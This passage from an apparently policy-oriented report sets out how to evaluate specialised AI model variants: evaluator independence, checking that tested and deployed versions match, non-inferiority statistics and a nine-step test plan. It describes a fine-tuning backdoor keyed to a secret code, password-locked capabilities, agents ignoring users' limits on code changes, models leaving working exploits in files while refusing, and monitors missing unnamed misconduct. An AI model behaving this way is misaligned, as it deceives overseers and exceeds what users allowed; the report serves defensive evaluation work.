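METR and Redwood stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that when writing the report they had considered that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator that will need access again has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to be.

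Control over publication was still in dispute in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

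OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But when METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system earlier, between 21 July and 11 August, the terms did not allow them to disclose redactions independently, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

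Outside evaluation is still largely voluntary, although from 2028 an Illinois law will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

### Does the tested version match the one in use?

Outside testers often start work before a model is finished. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI gave the testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and final launch candidates. If testers get only an early checkpoint, later training could make their results outdated before customers see the model.

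The simplest precaution is a version record that identifies the weights, any extra weights loaded alongside them, the standing instructions, the classifiers, the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed. A product name and date are not enough, because OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once in August.

A cryptographic fingerprint can make part of the record checkable. A program called a hash function turns the file of weights into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The check would work as follows:

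1. Before the test, the developer computes the fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint with the results.
3. At release, someone computes the fingerprint of the weights in the product and compares the two.

The developer can publish the fingerprint without revealing the weights, but a match proves only that the weight files are identical. GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra could have the same fingerprint even though Astra refuses more biology questions. To capture such differences, the record would also need separate fingerprints for the instructions and classifiers.

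A mismatch between fingerprints can also mislead. Developers often store weights as less precise numbers to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint completely but may hardly affect the model's behaviour. The developer should therefore fingerprint the version it runs and give that version to the evaluator.

The third step is also hard for an outsider, who sees only the model's answers, not the file that produced them. A special chip could help by measuring the software as it loads and signing the measurement with a secret key built into the chip. The outsider could then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one. The security company OPAQUE (2026) has announced an open standard, TRACE, for recording this kind of evidence, including which software ran and which policies applied.

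OPAQUE sells technology for this purpose, and its announcement is not evidence that the method works for a model as large as Astra. The signature also covers only the machine that produced it. A developer could run the tested version on that machine and send customers' requests to a different one, so each answer would need its own proof.

Without special hardware, an evaluator can send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers. If each version always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and they differ on a share d of all prompts, the chance that n random prompts reveal a difference is:

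P(difference found) = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If two models differed on 1% of prompts, testing 300 prompts would reveal the difference about 95% of the time. Real models vary their answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator would need several answers to each prompt and a statistical comparison. Even then, the method can miss a difference that appears only in special cases, such as skills that researchers have deliberately locked behind a password in test models. An embedded evaluator who can inspect the servers and compute the fingerprint directly would provide stronger evidence than any number of prompts.

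### Developers' objections

Developers' clearest objection is the risk of theft. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' sources. Measures under discussion include having employees observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Observers would protect secrets, but employees may speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague listening.

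Testing in a secure facility also reduces the risk of stolen weights. In the July review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. An evaluator could test a cyber variant in the same way. Most of the tests that matter for a variant require only a way to send it prompts with the safeguards on and off, so the risk of stolen weights is a poor reason to refuse them.

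Cost is a fair objection to testing every variant thoroughly. The developer has to supply computing, staff and a secure setting, and each comparison also requires runs of the base model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), a phrase that leaves developers plenty of room to decline.

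Staged access would keep the cost down. An evaluator could start by running a few hundred prompts on the variant and its base model, which would easily detect a difference as large as that between 2.0% and 95.0% on OpenAI's advanced cyber requests. If the variant was much more capable or willing, the evaluator would run longer tests. They would need access to the weights only to measure what further training could add.

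Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a working method for getting weapons advice from a biology model. Graded publication, which gives the developer more detail than the public, solves most of this problem. After the July review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary. This approach would be better if evaluators could also disclose how much the developer had removed and whether the removals affected their conclusions.

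In classified work, an agency may not want an outside evaluator to see its model, and a government evaluator may not want the developer to see its test prompts. A pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, addresses the second problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, and that DeepMind staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments.

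A government institute whose staff have security clearance could test a model like Claude Gov. It could keep the classified questions and answers secret and publish how often the model refuses an ordinary set of dangerous requests, compared with the public Claude model.

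## What should an evaluation of such a variant cover?

An evaluation should compare a specialised variant with its base model on the same tasks, and measure whether the variant is willing to do a task separately from how well it can do it. It should also cover subjects outside the specialism, how the variant behaves as an agent, and the controls on who can use it. A developer can reuse some of the base model's results, but it needs to justify reusing each one, because further training can change behaviour unintentionally.

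### What can carry over from the base model

OpenAI reuses most of GPT-5.5's safety results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing per answer, but it tested Pro separately on some biology questions. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, OpenAI reports that Pro scored 81.67%, just above the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored below it. On general biochemistry problems, Pro scored 39.26% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%. Relying on GPT-5.5's scores alone would have wrongly placed Pro below the expert baseline. That mistake would have had little effect because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, but it could matter for a model just below a threshold.

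OpenAI had found that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching High for self-improvement, so only a very large and unexpected gain could have changed the rating for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. This is a better reason for reusing GPT-5.5's assessment than the variant's training data being unrelated to self-improvement.

OpenAI's claim about cyber refusals is weaker. According to OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 inherits its base model's cyber safeguards and still refuses requests for malware or credential theft, but the card gives no refusal rate. Training can weaken refusals by accident, so testing this claim was more important than testing the one about self-improvement. A few hundred requests each to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and its base model would have been enough to detect a large change in the refusal rate.

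A developer can reasonably reuse a result from the base model if that model was far from any threshold and the new training gives no reason to expect the result to change. If the weights have changed, the developer should also run a short check on the variant. This rule is based on reasoning rather than published experiments.

### When developers have to test again

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI gives these examples:

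- a frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff use it;
- a major change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, that makes the earlier reports no longer applicable;
- an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

The last example is circular, because a developer may discover an unexpected gain only by testing. The third example is more useful for restricted variants. If the safeguards report for a base model relies on refusals, it no longer applies to a variant that OpenAI has trained to comply. Removing the guardrails for approved users, as in Daybreak Blue, could also make the report outdated, even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so outsiders can't easily predict which variants will get a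 full assessment.

Much of the framework, which OpenAI is rewriting, dates to 2023, according to Free Press Journal. The company's newer documents put more weight on testing during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. Both rules would help with a variant like GPT-6 Cyber, but it is less clear that they would apply when OpenAI loosens a classifier for a model it has already released.

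The EU Code exempts models from independent evaluation if they are similar to a safe model. This exemption should depend on which requests a model complies with as well as on its capability. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, have the same capability rating but differ greatly in which requests they answer.

### A statistical test for "no more dangerous"

Developers often treat a statistically insignificant difference as no difference. In the GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI describes the model as on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking on difficult requests for disallowed content, and notes that most of the declines are not significant. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925. The card does not give the number of requests or the size of decline that would have been unacceptable.

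A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, as with GPT-Rosalind-5.5's unpaired result on laboratory troubleshooting. Relying on significance also rewards weak testing, because a developer that uses fewer test questions is less likely to find a difference.

A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. The developer first chooses a margin, M, the largest increase in dangerous capability it would accept. It then tests both models and calculates an upper confidence bound on the difference:

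upper bound = d + 1.645 × SE

The variant passes only if the upper bound, d + 1.645 × SE, is below M, where d is the variant's success rate minus the base model's and SE is the standard error of that difference. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so a variant whose true increase equals M would pass about 5% of the time. Using fewer tasks increases the standard error and makes the variant more likely to fail, which gives the developer a reason to test on enough tasks.

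Suppose both models succeed on 40% of tasks, and each attempts n separate tasks. The standard error is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n), or √(0.48 / n). If there is no true difference, the expected value of d is zero. For the expected bound to fall below a margin of 5 percentage points:

1.645 × √(0.48 / n) < 0.05

n > 0.48 × (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 520

The developer therefore needs about 520 tasks per model. Even then, a variant only as capable as the base model would fail about half the time, because its score would be slightly higher by chance in half of all tests. To give such a variant an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs more than twice as many tasks.

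| Margin | Tasks per model for the expected bound to pass | Tasks per model for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 130 | 300 |
| 5 points | 520 | 1,190 |
| 2 points | 3,250 | 7,420 |

OpenAI's troubleshooting test has 156 questions. If two equally good models each had a 40% success rate and their results were unpaired, the upper bound on the difference between their scores would be about 9 percentage points on average. The test can detect a large increase in risk, but it is too small to rule out a moderate one.

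Pairing the results on shared tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, halves the number needed for a 5-point margin to 260.

Choosing the margin is a judgement about risk, and the developer should make it before seeing any results. For the biochemistry problems, OpenAI decided in advance that a jump of 30 points from one model to the next would call for further investigation. But GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored about 31%, so its successor could have nearly doubled that score without triggering an investigation. A limit this wide can't support a claim that a new model is no more dangerous. OpenAI also compared the limit with the scores themselves, rather than with their upper bounds.

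NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency. It recommends a larger buffer between estimated and real-world risk when the possible harm is more severe or less certain. In the test above, a larger buffer means a smaller M.

A developer could still let risk grow through a series of variants. If each scores 4 points higher than the last, five variants add 20 points, and every one might pass a test with a 5-point margin if the test is large enough. Comparing each variant with the same early model prevents this. The test also only compares one model with another, so a variant of a model that OpenAI already rates Critical can pass and still be extremely dangerous.

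### A test plan in nine steps

The plan below starts with records because they help a tester decide which later tests to run. Experiments or official guidance support some parts of the plan, while only argument supports others.

| Step | Question it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the lineage and training data | What changed? | Experiment and guidance |
| 2. Name the users and threats | Who could cause harm, and how? | Guidance |
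| 3. Run both models with safeguards on and off | Which change caused a result? | Guidance, with argument alone for one combination |
| 4. Measure compliance and capability separately | Is the variant more willing, more skilled or both? | Experiment |
| 5. Test other domains | Did training change anything else? | Experiment |
| 6. Test whether agents stay in scope | Does the variant do things nobody asked for? | Developers' own tests |
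| 7. Test vetting, monitoring and revocation | Do the controls on users work? | Guidance, with argument alone for vetting |
| 8. Fix the retest triggers | When do the results expire? | Developers' policies, with argument alone for a time limit |
| 9. Report the results | Can others check and use them? | Guidance |

### Steps 1 and 2: the record and the threats

Testers find more problems when they can see a model's training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) compared different sets of tools for their agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data and compare the model before and after training. For each set of tools, they ran 20 audits on each of 13 fine-tuned models, eight of which were malicious. The table shows how often the agent caught the malicious models when it wrongly flagged 1% of the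 harmless ones.

| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All the tools | 56.2% |

In one attack, the training taught the model a secret code. The model gave harmful answers to requests written in the code but otherwise seemed safe. The agent learned the code from the training examples and used it to expose the harmful behaviour. Without those examples, a tester would have had little chance of writing a request in the code.

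These percentages are rough, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% error rate means one wrong audit. The malicious jobs are also an extreme case, since a developer rarely hides a code in its own training data. But the agent's tendency to flag accidental losses of safety would help a developer checking its own variant.

The training record should identify the exact base model, the sources of the training data, the share of examples that show a refusal, and the graders used in reinforcement learning. NIST also recommends keeping test material out of the training data and measuring any overlap. For GPT-6 Cyber, a tester could use this record to check how closely the reported simulation of the Hugging Face break-in resembled OpenAI's honeypot test.

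For the second step, NIST recommends writing a "threat profile" for each way someone might misuse the model. The profile identifies the person or group, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that could follow. The developer then compares the model's help with what the person could get from existing tools.

A restricted variant needs separate threat profiles for a dishonest employee at an approved company, someone who steals that employee's account, and someone who steals the weights. The first two use the variant with its safeguards, so tests of the finished product apply to them. For the weight thief, evaluators should test a version with refusals removed, or even a worst-case variant.

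NIST's draft covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. It applies only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes Cisco's 8-billion-parameter security model. Developers can use the same method for smaller models, but they also need to evaluate the risk that a model causes harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's framework treats a misaligned model as a separate route to severe harm.

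### Step 3: both models, with and without safeguards

NIST suggests testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards and as part of a finished product. A developer should do this for the variant and its base model on the same tasks, which gives four combinations:

- the base model with its public safeguards;
- the base model without them;
- the variant without them;
- the variant with the base model's public safeguards.

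The case for testing the fourth combination, which OpenAI left out of its August comparison of Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, is based only on argument. If customers will get a different set of safeguards, the developer should also test the variant with those.

Testing only the public product can hide what the model itself would do. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on a large set of security tasks. Among the seven closed models, the providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of refusals. Every refusal by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a filter. OpenAI found that, with the guardrails off, Sol itself refused about 98% of the company's advanced cyber requests. The two results are compatible because when a filter blocks a request, the tester can't see whether the model would have refused it.

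To compare two models' skills, evaluators need versions of both that rarely refuse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US government's CAISI a launch version and one with reduced refusals for biology. CAISI compared both with a helpful-only GPT-5 and found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security. Comparing a reduced-refusal model with a helpful-only one is fairer than comparing it with a public model that refuses many of the questions.

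### Step 4: compliance and capability

CyberDualEval is a useful template for this step because it scores refusals and successes separately. Saebo and colleagues built it from 430 known software flaws. For each flaw, they asked a model to analyse the code, write a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real) and write a working exploit. Each request started afresh, so refusing one did not affect the others.

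Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would take someone towards an attack. The scale runs from showing only that the flaw is reachable (level 1) to achieving the attack or needing only trivial changes to do so (level 4). To check the scale, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With a level 4 example, one model succeeded on 26 of 27 flaws, up from 15 without it.

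By default, the benchmark counts code analysis and proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 as safe, and everything else as risky. Automatic checks confirm success on some tasks. In one check, the model's script must recover a random secret from the flawed program and fail to recover it from the repaired one. A response that only looks like an exploit doesn't count as a success, although it does in OpenAI's completion rate.

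Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, however low the risk. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of correct answers and correct refusals, but simply answering analysis questions and refusing everything else would have scored slightly higher. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks. Attackers already have these models, so they are a fair baseline for judging what a restricted cyber variant would add.

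Refusal counts can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before it refused. In 12 cases, a model refused but had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files. A tester should therefore inspect the files as well as the final answer.

The test should also include several descriptions of the user's job or project, because customers of a restricted variant will often give one and it can change how a model responds. When Saebo and colleagues said that the request was for a student's lab assignment, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of risky requests, down from 54.5%. The same sentence reduced the share of safe requests that Claude Opus 5.5 answered from 53.4% to 37.0%.

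The published study did not include a restricted variant, and the benchmark's scoring would have to change to suit one. It treats every exploit as a request that a model should refuse, but GPT-5.6-Cyber's customers pay for exploits. A developer would have to label requests by whether an approved customer is allowed to make them. The expert ratings are also imperfect, since pairs of experts agreed 82% of the time on which side of the safety line a proof of concept fell. Each model attempted each request only once, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

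### Steps 5 and 6: other domains and conduct

Because of emergent misalignment, a test confined to the variant's subject can miss serious problems. A simple check is to send the base model and the variant the same harmful requests from many areas. Egler and colleagues' agent had 330 such requests in 11 categories, including malware and physical harm. The agent did much better when it could adapt the requests to the training data. A developer can likewise write some of the requests in the style of its training examples and add the standing instructions that customers will use.

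If the check finds a change, the developer should rerun the base model's full tests for that area on the variant. These tests should also include ordinary questions, since the helpful-only GPT-4o gave some of its worst advice on them.

Agents need a separate test because they can cause harm through actions that no user requested. OpenAI's honeypot test covers one such action, and another OpenAI method covers a wider range of misconduct. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took records of its staff's coding sessions, stopped each one partway through and had the new model continue. A simulator replaced the tools that could have affected real systems. A judge model asked to pick out the real session was right only 52.5% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

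A monitor then rated the misconduct from 0 to 4. Both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and never reached level 4. GPT-5.5 showed slightly more low-level misconduct, such as ignoring a user's limits on what code it could change. A developer could run the same comparison between a variant and its base model. But OpenAI's sessions came from its own engineers, and a penetration tester's work would present different opportunities for misconduct. So the developer would need records from trial customers, with their permission, or realistic invented sessions.

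### Step 7: vetting, monitoring and revocation

Restricted variants depend on controls over their users, and developers publish far less evidence about these controls than about their models. OpenAI says in its framework that it will choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a minimum level. NIST recommends periodically attacking the misuse detectors to see what they miss, and considering drills for urgent incidents.

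A developer should test how well its monitor catches misuse by customers, including types of misuse missing from the monitor's instructions. OpenAI ran this kind of test for misbehaving models, using its internal monitor for coding agents. The monitor caught 97.6% of cases that staff had rated as level 3, but only 69% of borderline ones. OpenAI then removed the description of each type of misconduct from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type nobody had thought of. Without the description, the monitor rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases as level 3, and human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4.

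The developer could test its vetting by hiring a team to submit fake applications. This proposal is based only on reasoning, not on empirical evidence. Even if the developer rejected all of 30 fake applications, the true acceptance rate for similar applications could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The test also wouldn't detect a dishonest employee at a genuine company, which monitoring would need to catch.

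Revocation is easier to test because the developer can stage misuse on a test account and time how long it takes to notice the misuse, review the case and cut off access. The result matters most for a model without real-time blocking, such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

### Steps 8 and 9: retesting and reporting

The developer should decide before release which changes will require new tests. These should include new weights, looser safeguards, new tools and a wider group of customers. New weights should require tests even if the product keeps its name, as GPT-5.5-Cyber did when its weights changed in June 2026. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI says it watches for material changes in a customer's approved use or users. If many customers made such changes, the developer would have reason to repeat the relevant tests.

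Small differences between a pre-release version and the final model can also matter. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the final model, and planned to repeat its tests on the final one. A developer should likewise repeat, on the final model, any test whose result affected its decision to release.

Old results can also underestimate a model's capabilities once prompts and tools improve, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI says in its framework that it follows such advances and reassesses its tests when necessary. Having results expire after a fixed period, such as six months, would be a useful backstop, although the exact length would be based on argument rather than data.

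NIST recommends publishing the methods and results of tests before and after release, with as much detail as is safe, and updating the report for each major version. For a variant, the report should give the results for each combination of model and safeguards, the number of tasks, the confidence intervals and the margin. It should also list every result reused from the base model and explain why it was reused, so that readers can dispute the reuse of one result without doubting the whole report.

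### An invented example: a chemistry variant

Suppose a company trains a chemistry variant of an AI model for 40 drug manufacturers. The variant plans syntheses, orders materials from suppliers, and answers questions about toxic compounds that the base model refuses to answer.

The company can't rely on biology tests to assess a variant trained on chemistry, because that training could improve the model's chemistry skills without improving its biology skills. OpenAI uses biology tests as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category because biological threats could be more severe. That is reasonable for a general model, whose skills in the two subjects may rise together.

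To measure skill, the company writes 600 harmless troubleshooting tasks that require the same laboratory knowledge as dangerous work. It sets a margin of 5 percentage points and reduces refusals in both models. The base model solves 246 tasks (41.0%) and the variant solves 255 (42.5%), a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | Upper bound (points) | Result |
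|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.8 | 6.2 | Fail |
| Paired | 1.8 | 4.5 | Pass |

The paired calculation uses the 121 tasks where the models disagreed. The variant was right on 65 of them and the base model on 56. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the paired result is the correct one, provided the company chose that method in advance.

The company then measures compliance with 300 legitimate but sensitive requests and 200 related to weapons.

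| Set-up | Legitimate requests answered | Weapons-related requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, safeguards on | 35% | 0% |
| Base model, safeguards off | 50% | 2% |
| Variant, base model's safeguards on | 60% | 1% |
| Variant, safeguards off | 92% | 9% |

The variant passes the skill test but fails the compliance test. Without classifiers, which is how the company had planned to sell it, it answers 18 of the 200 weapons-related requests, compared with 4 for the base model. The old safeguards would cut the 18 to 2, but they would also block about a third of the legitimate requests that the variant otherwise answers. The cause may be that none of the new training examples shows a refusal. The company could add examples that do and train again, or build a narrower classifier. Both options would require another compliance test, and new training would also require another skill test.

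Finally, the company runs 300 simulated purchasing jobs, and the variant never orders anything it shouldn't. The true rate of unauthorised orders could still be as high as about 1%, or about ten a week if the variant handles 1,000 jobs a week, so the company has a person approve every order until it has more evidence.

### Costs and priorities for small developers

The computing for a full evaluation costs less than one might expect. CyberDualEval allows up to five million tokens for each of 1,290 requests, or 6.45 billion tokens per model. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, testing the variant and its base model would cost at most $6,450 each. Experts' time is probably the larger expense, especially in biology and chemistry, where few people can write good questions. Saebo and colleagues have published their code, so a small security company can start from existing tasks.

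NIST recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving on to more intensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This works only if low scores aren't caused by the model refusing to answer. A small developer that fine-tunes another company's model through an online service usually can't switch off that company's safeguards or obtain a version that never refuses, so it has to ask the original developer for results from tests run under those conditions. NIST says developers who adapt a model should use such information as their starting point.

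Evaluators with a small budget should first test which requests the variant complies with. Sending a few hundred requests to the base model and the variant, in the form customers will use, can reveal within days if the variant refuses far less often. If the variant can run code, send messages or spend money, evaluators should next test how it behaves when it does so. Detailed capability tests can wait if the base model is weak and the added training is modest, but not if the company is training a strong model to write exploits or plan laboratory work.

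A company that can't afford the necessary tests can instead reduce the risk by removing the tools, accepting fewer customers or keeping the original safeguards on. NIST likewise suggests a more limited release when the risk is too high or too uncertain.
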